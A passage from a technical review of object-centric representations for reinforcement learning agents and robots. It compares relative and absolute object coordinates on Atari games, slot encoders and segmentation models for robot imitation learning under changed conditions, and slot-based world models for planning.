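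The largest improvement came from also dividing the task over time. Haramati, Qi and colleagues added a diffusion model that proposes intermediate arrangements of the cubes, and used the value function to choose one that was reachable and close to the goal. This raised the success rate from 25.0% to 64.3% when the agent worked from images. In tests that used the cubes' true positions instead, the proposals moved 1.36 of the three cubes on average, compared with 2.96 for a network that predicted a single arrangement directly. Separate object descriptions made it possible to change one cube and copy the others, but the agent still needed a method that did this.

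All these control results come from simulations with a few clearly visible objects. Qi and colleagues also trained their model on recordings of a real robot, and it generated plausible future images, but they did not use it to control the robot. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) uses particles with the same attributes to predict how scenes change.

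## Atari with object lists supplied: absolute against relative coordinates

The agents that pushed cubes from images lost some performance because their perception was imprecise. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) removed this source of error in 13 Atari games by giving agents a correct list of the objects on the screen. Agents given each object's position on the screen still scored lower than one that learned from pixels. Switching to positions relative to the player's character doubled the score of a transformer (a network built from layers of attention), which then beat the pixel agent.

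### Reading objects from a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not available, but researchers run the games in an emulator, where they can read the console's working memory. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, worked out which memory cells hold each object's position, colour and other properties, so a program can list the objects in every frame without analysing the image. The lists are accurate but leave out scenery such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

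*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes Atari games by overwriting memory cells. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. The team trained pixel agents on the original games, then tested the agents and at least three people per game on altered versions.

In one altered version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21, while the human average hardly changed (−13.7 and −12.2). Agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so the game had not become harder. The original agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with the ball.

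Some of the other drops are weaker evidence. With all dangers removed from Kangaroo, people scored 12,200 and the agents scored 0, but agents trained on this version also scored 0. They had never learned to finish the level, so they had no skill to transfer.

### The player as the origin

Derstroff and colleagues call their coordinates ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor). The anchor is one chosen object, usually the player's character. For an object i with position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, the agent receives

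R(pᵢ − p_a) and R(vᵢ − v_a)

where p_a and v_a are the anchor's position and velocity, and the matrix R rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. The Atari characters have no meaningful heading, so there R changes nothing and the formula is a plain subtraction.

In Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons on several platforms. With positions written as (row, column), if the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the cauldron's relative position is (1 − 1, 5 − 0) = (0, 5). If the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9), the relative position is the same, (3 − 3, 9 − 4) = (0, 5). The agent should move right in both cases. On a grid of 8 rows and 10 columns, 40 different pairs of absolute positions put the cauldron five columns to the player's right in the same row, and relative coordinates turn all 40 into the same input.

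The subtraction also makes it easier to tell whether the cauldron is in the player's row. With absolute coordinates, the agent has to judge whether two numbers are the same, as in the odd-one-out task, and it can't do that by adding up one term per coordinate. With relative coordinates, it only has to check whether one number is 0.

Shifting the whole scene by b leaves the input unchanged, because (pᵢ + b) − (p_a + b) = pᵢ − p_a. When the anchor has a heading, rotating the whole scene also leaves the input unchanged. The displacement between any two objects can still be found by subtracting their relative positions. But the anchor's own position and velocity are lost, since Asterix is now always at (0, 0) and at rest. The agent can detect that Asterix is near the edge of the screen only if the list contains a fixed object as a landmark.

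### Five agents on thirteen games

Derstroff and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for 40 million frames, using five random seeds. Each entry in the object list gave an object's type, position and velocity. The transformer averaged its outputs over the objects, while the MLP took the whole list as one vector.

The table shows human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of the results, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating.

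| Input | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional network | 0.69 |
| Absolute coordinates | MLP | 0.62 |
| Absolute coordinates | Transformer | 0.54 |
| Relative coordinates | MLP | 0.77 |
| Relative coordinates | Transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 |

Representing objects separately was therefore not enough to beat pixels, even with perfect detection. The absolute transformer's 95% confidence interval (0.51 to 0.58) lies below the pixel agent's (0.66 to 0.72). In the object-slot benchmark, by contrast, an attention policy given the true state solved comparison tasks that the pixel agents could not solve.

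The two transformers differ only in their coordinates. The subtraction removes some information and adds none, so ORBiT's gain must come from making the useful relations easier to learn. The transformer may have gained more than the MLP because its first layer processes one object at a time and so needs attention to bring in the player's position, whereas an MLP's first layer receives every object at once and can compute a difference with weights of 1 and −1. Derstroff and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, that once the coordinates are relative, a transformer can process each object separately and combine the results, while an MLP has to learn the relations anew for its fixed list.

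The averages hide large differences between games:

| Game | Pixels | Absolute transformer | ORBiT | Relative MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,800 | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,265 |
| Gopher | 1,149 | 2,866 | 7,985 | 6,808 |
| Tennis | −6 | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| Boxing | 92 | −11 | 90 | 91 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Space Invaders | 735 | 424 | 513 | 488 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,907 | 217 | 2,449 | 3,643 |
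| Amidar | 578 | 105 | 195 | 347 |

ORBiT beat the absolute transformer in 11 of the 13 games, but it beat the pixel agent in only four (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis). The pixel agent had the higher average in eight, sometimes by very little, and the two tied in Freeway. ORBiT leads overall because its wins were mostly much larger than its defeats, so this lead does not show that relative object lists are the better input for a typical game.

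Relative coordinates are not always enough. In Asterix, the game used to illustrate the method, the MLP received the same relative coordinates as ORBiT but scored less than half as much as the pixel agent. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that lacking the paddle's absolute position hurt ORBiT's performance in Pong, but the relative MLP also lacked it and scored 18.

### Lists and pictures of the same objects

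An object list also discards the layout of the screen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) compared a list in absolute coordinates with images that show only the objects. In one version, called planes, each type of object has its own black-and-white image, with a white box wherever an object of that type appears.

The list did worse than ordinary pixels in seven of the ten games with results for both. In Breakout it scored 49, compared with 290 for pixels and 380 for planes. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 1,697, compared with 3,174 for pixels and 7,188 for planes. The planes also leave out the scenery, so its removal evidently didn't cause the list's lower scores.

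A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so two neighbouring objects produce the same local pattern wherever they are. This gives it some of the benefit of relative coordinates without needing an anchor. The comparison between lists and pictures is not fully controlled, because the list covered two frames, the pictures covered four, and the networks differed.

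Agents can also use lists and pictures together with pixels. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examined adding object masks to an agent's input in one game, Frostbite. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that combining object pictures with pixels improved robustness and sample efficiency over pixels alone.

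The 2025 study also tested all the agents on altered games. When the two boxers in Boxing changed colour, the pixel agent's score dropped from 96 to −2, while the list agent's stayed at 100. But with the motionless opponent in Pong, the list agent's score fell from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible result, while the pixel agent's fell only to −4. An agent whose picture showed the objects in their original colours on a blank background still scored 20. A list thus protects an agent from changes in appearance but can leave it relying on the wrong object. When all the cars in Freeway were stopped, which makes crossing trivial, every agent's score fell from between 30 and 33 to below 8.

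### Shifted screens and altered games

Derstroff and colleagues tested the agents without retraining them. They shifted the whole scene in one test, shuffled the order of the object list in another, and altered the games with HackAtari in a third. The table shows how much of its performance each agent lost. The scene-shift and HackAtari tests each used ten games.

| Agent | Scene shifted | List shuffled | Game altered |
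|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | – | 7% |
| Absolute MLP | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Absolute transformer | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Relative MLP | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| ORBiT | 1% | about 0% | 4% |

ORBiT is guaranteed to pass the first test because its formula keeps the input unchanged, and the second because it averages over the objects. The altered games are more informative. When the opponent in Pong became invisible, the absolute transformer's score fell from 18 to −20, while ORBiT's went from 13 to 14. The invariance cannot explain this difference, since an agent can still follow the opponent after the paddle's position is subtracted.

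On the altered games, relative coordinates did clearly better than absolute ones but barely better than pixels. The pixel agent lost only 7%, which is surprisingly little given the earlier HackAtari results, partly because of the alterations chosen. This test's version of Freeway with stopped cars left the pixel agent's score at 32, whereas the 2025 study's version reduced it from 32 to 7. Averaging the middle half of the results can also hide complete failures. In Ms. Pac-Man's second maze, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466. Shifting coordinates cannot compensate for a new maze, because the maze changes where the agent can go.

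*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, with built-in object lists and rules that researchers can edit directly. In tests on 15 games, PPO agents performed worse under most modifications, including those that made the game simpler. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues caution that some modifications also change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean an agent has generalised poorly.

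### Which object to measure from

In all the relative-coordinate experiments, a person chose the anchor using knowledge of the task. The anchor was the player's character in Atari and the ball in Foosball, a simulation of table football in which each side controls four rods. Derstroff and colleagues trained the Foosball agents by self-play and then had them compete for 50,000 goals per pairing. ORBiT conceded 73 goals to the absolute transformer and 330 to an MLP that received the rods' positions and velocities and the ball's position as one vector.

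This MLP beat the absolute transformer by 46,105 goals to 3,895. As in Atari, a separate description of each object helped only when the coordinates were relative. The matches included no MLP with relative coordinates, so they do not show how much ORBiT's transformer contributed to its win over the MLP.

Derstroff and colleagues built Tag to study the anchor. In this game, the player chases a moving target around a square arena with five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. The player has a heading, so R now matters. If the player is at (2, 2) facing up and the target is at (2, 5), the relative position is (3, 0), three units straight ahead. The input is the same if the player is at (2, 2) facing right and the target is at (5, 2). This input closely matches what the player has to decide, because the actions are steering and acceleration.

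The table gives the number of catches in 500 steps:

| Coordinates | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Relative to the player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Relative to a landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |

When coordinates were relative to the player, the MLP did almost as well as the transformer, so in this task the coordinates mattered far more than the choice of network. ORBiT, trained with five distractors, also made about 22 catches with zero to ten of them. The MLP cannot take more than five distractors.

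Invariance to shifts of the whole scene does not by itself explain the gain from player-relative coordinates. Coordinates relative to a landmark are equally invariant, but the transformer did no better with them than with absolute coordinates. Because the landmark never moves, they are absolute coordinates with a different origin. The anchor has to be an object whose relation to the others determines what the agent should do.

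Derstroff and colleagues leave the automatic choice of an anchor to future work. Their method also requires the anchor to be present and correctly located at every step. Object positions read from a game's memory meet this requirement, but positions detected from camera images may not. If a detector misplaced the anchor, the relative coordinates of every other object in the list would shift too.

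## Robot imitation learning with object slots: tests under changed lighting, texture and clutter

A real robot must find objects in camera images because it has no game memory from which to read their positions. Slot encoders have been able to do this for ordinary photographs since 2022, and several teams have used them for imitation learning. Policies given slots usually performed better under new textures and lighting than policies given other features from the same vision network. New clutter was harder, because the encoder could put an unfamiliar object in the same slot as the object the robot needed. Most of these results come from one research group, and it is still unclear whether slots work better for robots than masks from a modern segmentation model.

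### From coloured shapes to photographs

Slot Attention originally learned by reconstructing pixels, which works when each object has its own plain colour. In a photograph, the model can reduce its reconstruction error quickly by matching broad areas of colour, whether or not those areas are objects. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) trained Slot Attention on everyday photographs, and the slots did not correspond to objects. Even with a large pretrained encoder, the model divided the images into striped regions.

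Their own method, DINOSAUR, makes the slots reconstruct features instead of pixels. DINO, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images, turns each patch of the image into a feature vector. Slot Attention divides the patches among the slots, and a decoder rebuilds the features from the slots. Training minimises

‖y − h‖²

where h stands for DINO's frozen features and y for their reconstruction.

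Consider a white mug with a red stripe in front of a white wall, and two slots that can each store one number. If the slots reconstruct pixels, with white as 1 and red as 0, one slot can take the wall and the white part of the mug while the other takes the stripe, and the error is zero. Suppose the slots instead reconstruct DINO features, with values of 0.9 for the white part of the mug, 0.8 for the stripe and 0.1 for the wall. Grouping the two parts of the mug now gives a squared error of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, while grouping the white part with the wall gives 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. DARLA used a similar remedy, reconstructing features instead of pixels, when its encoder left out hats and cans.

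DINOSAUR correctly located at least one object in 67.2% of COCO photographs, compared with 58.8% for TokenCut, a method designed for locating objects. An encoder trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one, as long as it was trained to reconstruct DINO's features, so the change of reconstruction target was the essential step. One remaining weakness was that an engineer has to fix the number of slots in advance, even though the right number differs from image to image. With one of the two decoders, the model also tended to put several objects of the same kind into one slot, which would be a problem for a robot that has to pick up one of two cups.

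### One vector, a grid or ten slots

Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, tested whether such slots help a robot. They compared encoders that pass different numbers of vectors, called tokens, to the policy:

| Kind of input | Encoders | Tokens per image | What one token describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | R3M, VC-1 | 1 | The whole image |
| Dense | ResNet-50 | 49 | One cell of a grid |
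| Dense | DINOv2, Theia | 196 | One cell of a finer grid |
| Slots | DINOSAUR, DINOSAUR-Rob | 10 | A group of patches, ideally one object |
| Segmentation | SAM with DINOv2 | 10 | The area inside one mask |

ResNet-50 is an ordinary image classifier. R3M and VC-1 were trained partly on first-person video, and Theia combines what several vision networks have learned. An attention layer compares every pair of tokens, so it makes 38,416 comparisons for 196 tokens and 100 for ten slots.

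Both slot encoders use DINOv2, the successor to DINO, and carry slot information from one video frame to the next. DINOSAUR's slot layers were trained on COCO photographs, while those of DINOSAUR-Rob were trained on a mixture of three collections of robot recordings. Every encoder stayed frozen, and a transformer policy of the same design took its tokens, the instruction and the robot's joint positions as input.

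Chapin and colleagues ran tests in two simulators, MetaWorld and LIBERO, and on a real Franka arm. MetaWorld has simple tabletop tasks, while LIBERO has 90 tasks in kitchens, offices and living rooms. The Franka had to stack bowls in a pan, put a screwdriver in a drawer, put cans in a bin and place plates in a rack, with 50 demonstrations of each task. Under familiar conditions, slots roughly matched or beat the best other encoders. DINOSAUR-Rob succeeded 76% of the time in MetaWorld and 77% in LIBERO. The LIBERO tests did not include changed conditions.

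The next table shows success rates, in per cent, with added distracting objects, replaced textures or changed lighting. The Franka tests did not include changed lighting.

| Encoder | MetaWorld: distractors | MetaWorld: textures | MetaWorld: lighting | Franka: distractors | Franka: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VC-1 | 6 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
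| DINOv2 | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| DINOSAUR | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| DINOSAUR-Rob | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

In MetaWorld, slot models did clearly better than Theia, the best dense encoder, with new textures and lighting, but Theia did far better with distractors. Averaged over the three changes, Theia scored 47%, while the slot models DINOSAUR and DINOSAUR-Rob scored 46% and 49%, so these simulated tests do not show a general advantage for slots over Theia. Training the slot model on robot recordings improved results with distractors but slightly worsened them with new textures and lighting.

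The gap was wider on the Franka. Plain ResNet-50 did about as well as DINOSAUR-Rob under familiar conditions, but averaged 12% under the two changes, compared with 41% for DINOSAUR-Rob and 28% for DINOSAUR. The researchers could therefore infer little about robustness from a good score in the training environment.

These percentages are based on 12 attempts per task and condition, or 48 per condition. Under familiar conditions, DINOSAUR-Rob succeeded 56% of the time and DINOSAUR 48%, a difference of about four attempts that could easily be chance. Under changed conditions, DINOSAUR-Rob succeeded in roughly 39 of 96 attempts and DINOSAUR in roughly 27, which is better evidence that the robot recordings helped. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than robot footage itself. Slot encoders trained on only one of the three collections reached 45%, 38% and 26% on the Franka,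 all below the 48% that DINOSAUR reached after training on ordinary photographs.

The comparison between DINOSAUR and DINOv2 is the best controlled, because both start from the same frozen features. But DINOSAUR's extra layers were trained on additional photographs and could carry information between frames. A control trained on the same photographs that used ordinary attention to compress the 196 tokens to ten would show how much the competition between slots contributed.

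These shifts also depart more from the policy's training data than from the encoders'. The policy learned from a few dozen demonstrations per task, but the encoders had already trained on large image collections that included varied lighting and textures, though not these specific scenes.

### When slots merge

To find out why distractors were so disruptive, Chapin and colleagues looked at which patches were assigned to each slot. The slots for the background and the arm's main body hardly changed, but some distractor patches were assigned to the slots for the gripper or the target object. This changes what those slots contain, because a slot is a weighted average of its patches' features. For example, if a cube's slot averages two equally weighted patches with features 2 and 1, it holds 1.5. Adding a distractor patch with feature 6 at the same weight raises that to 3, although the cube has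 not changed.

More slots should leave room for the distractors. Chapin and colleagues varied the number of slots without retraining the encoder and trained a new policy for each setting. With distractors present, DINOSAUR-Rob's success rate was 34% with four slots, 46% with the usual ten and 60% with 20. But on the ordinary scenes, success fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with more. The researchers suggest that the spare slots split useful objects into parts, which made it harder for the policy to distinguish the relevant slots.

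### Earlier tests from the same laboratory

*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) preceded the study. Its MetaWorld results for the slot encoders, Theia and several others are identical to the 2026 figures, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The main difference is DINOv2's average under changed conditions, which rose from 18% in the 2025 paper to 39% in the 2026 one, reducing DINOSAUR's lead over it from 28 points to 7.

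The earlier paper does test lighting on a real robot, a low-cost SO-100 arm that attempted each of five tasks ten times. Slots did well under new lighting mainly when the encoder tracked them through time. DINOSAUR succeeded in 30% of attempts, no better than ResNet-50 at 32%. VIDEOSAUR, a slot model for video that also learns to keep its features consistent over time, did best, with 50%, or 58% after training on robot recordings.

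In another simulated study, *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) compared R3M with SAVi, a video version of Slot Attention that learns from pixels. On a cube-pushing task under familiar conditions, R3M succeeded 88% of the time and SAVi 69%. When the distractors had new colours, R3M's success rate fell to 26% and SAVi's to 55%. R3M stayed ahead when the background colour or the distractors' size changed. On a harder task, lifting the cube to a set position, SAVi succeeded 56% of the time and R3M never did. Unlike R3M, however, SAVi had been trained on images of these tasks.

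### New positions instead of new appearances

All of these tests changed how the scene looked. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, kept the appearance constant and varied where things were. In their simulated PickCube task, a Franka arm had to lift a red cube to a target position, after training on 1,000 demonstrations. They compared frozen DINO features with SPOT, a slot encoder built on DINO, using two cameras:

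| Input | Tokens from both cameras | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One global vector per camera | 2 | 32.6% |
| 4 × 4 grid per camera | 32 | 31.7% |
| 14 × 14 grid per camera | 392 | 1.0% |
| Seven slots per camera | 14 | 55.0% |

The small grid has 16 times as many tokens as the global input but performed no better. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the tokens matters and their number does not. This goes further than the evidence allows, because a 4 × 4 grid is very coarse for a task that requires finding a small cube. The full grid would have been the better test, but it used so much memory that its policy received only one frame and predicted one action at a time, while the other policies received five frames and predicted ten actions. Li and colleagues do not attribute the 1.0% to the number of tokens.

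The simulator drew new test placements at random, in the same way as the training placements. PickCube therefore measures how well a policy learns the task from limited data more than how well it generalises to a changed environment.

Giving the policies the target's coordinates helped about as much as using slots did. The policies in the table also received the target's coordinates in each camera image, calculated from its true position in the simulator. Without these coordinates, the slot policy's success rate dropped from 55.0% to 31.0%. With exact camera calibration and sharper images, it rose to 68.7%.

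The same design stacked one cube on another in only 5.3% of attempts. In 72% of attempts, the robot never grasped the cube. As the arm approached, it hid the cube from one camera, and SPOT has no memory of earlier frames.

### Slots that follow the instruction

An ordinary slot encoder divides an image the same way whatever the robot's task. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) uses the instruction to guide the division. A language tool extracts the nouns from an instruction such as "put the cans in the bin", adds "robot arm", and passes these terms to CLIP's text encoder. Each resulting vector initialises one slot.

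Training has two stages:

1. The slots learn from labelled photographs. They must reconstruct DINOv2's features, and the area that each named slot claims must match its noun. A further penalty discourages one slot from claiming everything.
2. The policy learns from demonstrations while the slot layers continue to adapt, slowly, to the robot's images. The policy's errors never change the slots, which still learn only from their own objectives.

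The policy also receives the centre of each slot's mask, meaning the area the slot claims. The table gives success rates in per cent, first under familiar and then under changed conditions:

| Encoder | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Franka |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 73.8 / 39.6 | 78.9 / 70.3 | 22.0 / about 0 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 71.8 / 43.8 | 77.5 / 65.3 | 40.2 / 12.4 |
| SAM with DINOv2 | 45.8 / 15.2 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 0 / 0 |
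| DINOSAUR | 73.2 / 46.0 | 77.3 / 73.2 | 40.1 / 27.2 |
| STORM | 74.8 / 52.3 | 89.6 / 83.1 | 55.2 / 41.9 |

STORM had the highest score in every column, and its lead over DINOSAUR suggests that language guidance helped. But on the Franka, STORM's results almost equal the 56% and 41% that DINOSAUR-Rob achieved on the same four tasks without that guidance. The policies and trials differed, and no one has compared the two encoders directly.

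Slots did not help by themselves. When the slot layers were trained from scratch on the robot demonstrations, MetaWorld success was 69.0% under familiar conditions and 32.5% under changed ones, both below frozen DINOv2. Removing the mask centres (two coordinates per slot) from the full system lowered its score under familiar conditions from 74.8% to 64.4%, also below DINOv2.

### Segmentation models as an alternative

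Slot encoders learn to separate objects without being shown their outlines. Segmentation models such as SAM (Segment Anything Model) learn from images with marked outlines, and they separate objects much better. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared both on synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects. Scores measured how closely the best predicted mask matched each object, with 100 for a perfect match. The best slot model scored 29.9, while SAM scored 69.7 and HQES, a segmentation model trained on only about 151,000 images, scored 63.8. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes.

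Rubinstein and colleagues also cut single objects out of photographs and used CLIP to classify them without their misleading backgrounds. On pictures of birds, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 83.6% to 92.1% with masks from a slot model and to 96.0% with masks from HQES. But these figures depend on using the correct answer to choose which mask to classify. When the mask was chosen automatically, they fell to 83.8% and 86.8%. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved, but picking out the relevant one is not. They did not test control.

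The segmentation baseline did not learn the control tasks. Chapin and colleagues used SAM to find up to ten objects and averaged DINOv2's features inside each mask to represent them. They deliberately withheld the masks' coordinates, so the policy received information about what each object looked like but not where it was. A policy would struggle to grasp a can without knowing its position. Given how much mask centres helped STORM, this result provides little evidence about segmentation models in general.

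Missing coordinates probably don't fully explain the poor results, though. The SAM baseline in the STORM experiments also did badly, and Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen write that all their object-centric baselines received mask centres, which would include this one. The other suspected causes are that the masks changed erratically between frames and took too long to compute for a moving robot. Both are faults of a particular pipeline, so a fairer test would track each mask through time, supply its position and give the same policy either these tokens or slots.

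A separate team, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), combined the two approaches in *Object-Centric Conditioning for Visuomotor Flow Matching*. The slot encoder in their method, SlotFlow, learns from masks generated by SAM3, a newer version of SAM. The robot doesn't have to run SAM3 while it moves. SlotFlow uses one slot for the target and one for the background, along with the target's position in the image.

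On a simulated box-closing task with a new background, SlotFlow succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 12% for the same kind of policy without slots. When the box was moved by up to 15 centimetres, SlotFlow succeeded 80% of the time and the policy without slots 70%. SlotFlow's success rate on the moved box was only 66% when it used the slot without the position. On a real UR3 arm closing a drawer, SlotFlow succeeded in 85% of 20 attempts with a new tablecloth and 75% with the drawer moved, compared with 55% and 40% for the policy without slots. Averaging features inside SAM's masks again worked poorly. Li, Yang and colleagues trained each policy only once, and SlotFlow has nearly twice as many parameters as the policy it was compared with.

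### Shared authors and missing tests

Alexandre Chapin and Liming Chen of the École Centrale de Lyon co-wrote every robot study described here except SlotFlow. That includes the PickCube study, so it is not a fully independent check, even though its first author is from Darmstadt. SlotFlow is independent, but it handles only one target object at a time.

None of these experiments moved the camera, gave the robot an unfamiliar object to handle, or changed weight or friction. The Franka experiments also did not vary the lighting. No experiment tested whether a policy trained to move a certain number of objects could move more of them, an ability that was the main strength of the particle-based agents that pushed cubes.

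### Large pretrained robot policies

Many recent robot policies start from a very large pretrained network and have no slots. World action models, for example, start from networks that generate or edit images and video, then learn to predict both future images and the robot's actions. In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) asked why some of these pretrained networks produce more robust policies than others.

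They measured how each network's features move when the appearance of a scene changes but the correct action does not. If d is this movement and P projects onto the directions in which ordinary training scenes differ from one another, their score is

q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

Suppose the features have two entries and ordinary scenes differ only in the first. If dimming the light moves the features by (3, 4), the score is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. If it moves them by (0, 5), the score is 1, and a policy can ignore the effect of dimming without losing any information it needs. Rotating all the features leaves the score unchanged, so a high score does not require disentanglement.

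Chun and colleagues scored nine networks before any robot training, then trained a policy from each and tested it in LIBERO with new lighting, backgrounds, image noise and camera positions. Success rates ranged from 46.5% with the lowest-scoring network, the video generator Wan2.2 (0.594), to 89.0% with the highest-scoring one, the image editor FLUX.2 (0.799). Across all nine, the correlation between score and success was about 0.91, or about 0.8 without Wan2.2. The relationship was weaker for individual kinds of change. For example, an untrained copy of FLUX.2 scored higher for lighting than five of the other networks but produced the least robust policy under new lighting.

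The networks also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the correlation does not prove that the geometry caused the robustness. It does suggest that broad pre-training can separate irrelevant changes from useful information without dividing the scene into objects. Chun and colleagues tested no slot models, so their results don't show whether slots would improve a network that already scores well. *ObjDream* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding object-level representations to a large model that turns images and instructions into actions. It keeps an object's lasting identity separate from its changing state, and trains the model to predict the objects' current and future states as well as the robot's actions.

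## Planning with object-slot world models: slot quality and distribution shift

It is still unclear whether slots add anything to good pretrained features for robot policies. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) comes close to answering this question for agents that plan with a world model. Cleaner slots led to better plans, although the benefit levelled off. When the scene's appearance changed, the performance of the agent with slots dropped the least, but an agent that used pretrained features without slots did nearly as well.

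### Imagining actions before taking them

Most of the agents described so far have a policy that turns each representation directly into an action. A planning agent can do without one. It searches for actions that, according to its world model, lead to a goal, which the user supplies as an image:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into representations.
2. The planner draws random action sequences, and the world model predicts the representation that each sequence leads to.
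3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted representation and that of the goal. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats steps 2 and 3.
4. The agent carries out the resulting actions, takes a new image and starts again.

Researchers call this search the cross-entropy method. Suppose a block has to move from position 0 to position 3, and the world model correctly predicts that a push of size a moves it by a. Random pushes of 0, 2, 3.5 and 6 give squared distances to the goal of 9, 1, 0.25 and 9. The planner keeps the two closest, 2 and 3.5, which have a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.75, and draws the next pushes from a normal distribution with those values. Nazirjonov and colleagues drew 300 sequences per round, each covering 25 environment steps, and kept the best 30. They ran 30 rounds, so each plan used 9,000 imagined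 sequences.

The planner scores action sequences by comparing representations, so the encoder limits how good a plan can be. If the encoder leaves out the block, an action sequence that never touches the block can get a perfect score.

The four world models in this comparison differ in what they predict:

| World model | What it predicts | Encoder | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | One vector | Trained together with the world model | Between the two vectors |
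| DINO-WM | A grid of patch features | Frozen DINOv2 | Averaged over the grid |
| C-JEPA | Slots | VideoSAUR, built on frozen DINOv2 | Averaged over slots, after matching them |
| SlotContrast-WM | Slots | SlotContrast, built on DINOv3 | Averaged over slots, in fixed order |

*Do-JEPA* (2026) describes LeWM as trained end to end from pixels with a regulariser. A term like this is needed because the encoder could otherwise make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same vector.

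A planner that uses slots must match each predicted slot to a goal slot before comparing them. Suppose each slot holds one number, the world model predicts (2, 7), and the encoder describes the goal as (7, 2). The two scenes are identical, but comparing the slots in order gives an average squared distance of 25. C-JEPA's planner therefore searches for the pairing with the smallest total distance every time it scores a prediction. SlotContrast avoids this search because it is trained to keep each slot on the same object from frame to frame.

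Slots also change how much each object counts toward the score. If a robot arm covers 40 cells of a grid and a cube covers two, errors in the arm's position can dominate the score even when only the cube matters. In a slot model that separates them, the arm and the cube contribute one term each.

### Hiding slots during training

A world model can often predict an object's next position from its recent motion, without learning how objects affect each other. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Causal-JEPA* by hiding some slots during training. For each hidden object, C-JEPA receives only the slot from the earliest frame, which identifies the object, and must infer the later ones from the rest of the scene. If a pushed block is hidden, the best remaining evidence of where it went is the path of whatever pushed it. During planning, C-JEPA receives every past slot.

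The main control test was PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. All the world models started from frozen DINOv2 features:

| World model | Input per frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 vectors of 384 numbers | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's prediction network | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.7% |
| Slots with C-JEPA's prediction network, none hidden | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.0% |
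| C-JEPA, one slot hidden in training | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.7% |

Replacing the grid with slots, with no other changes, lowered DINO-WM's score by about 31 percentage points. C-JEPA's different prediction network and hidden slots recovered most of that loss, but C-JEPA did not plan better than the grid-based DINO-WM. Slots did make planning faster. C-JEPA's input is about 1% of the size of DINO-WM's, and it planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

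Hiding slots also helped on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, but the best number to hide depended on the encoder. With VideoSAUR slots, hiding four of the seven raised accuracy on "what if" questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With SAVi slots, hiding two raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

### Slot quality and planning success

VideoSAUR's slots on PushT split objects into pieces and mix them with the background, yet C-JEPA planned well with them. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore asked whether clean slots matter for planning.

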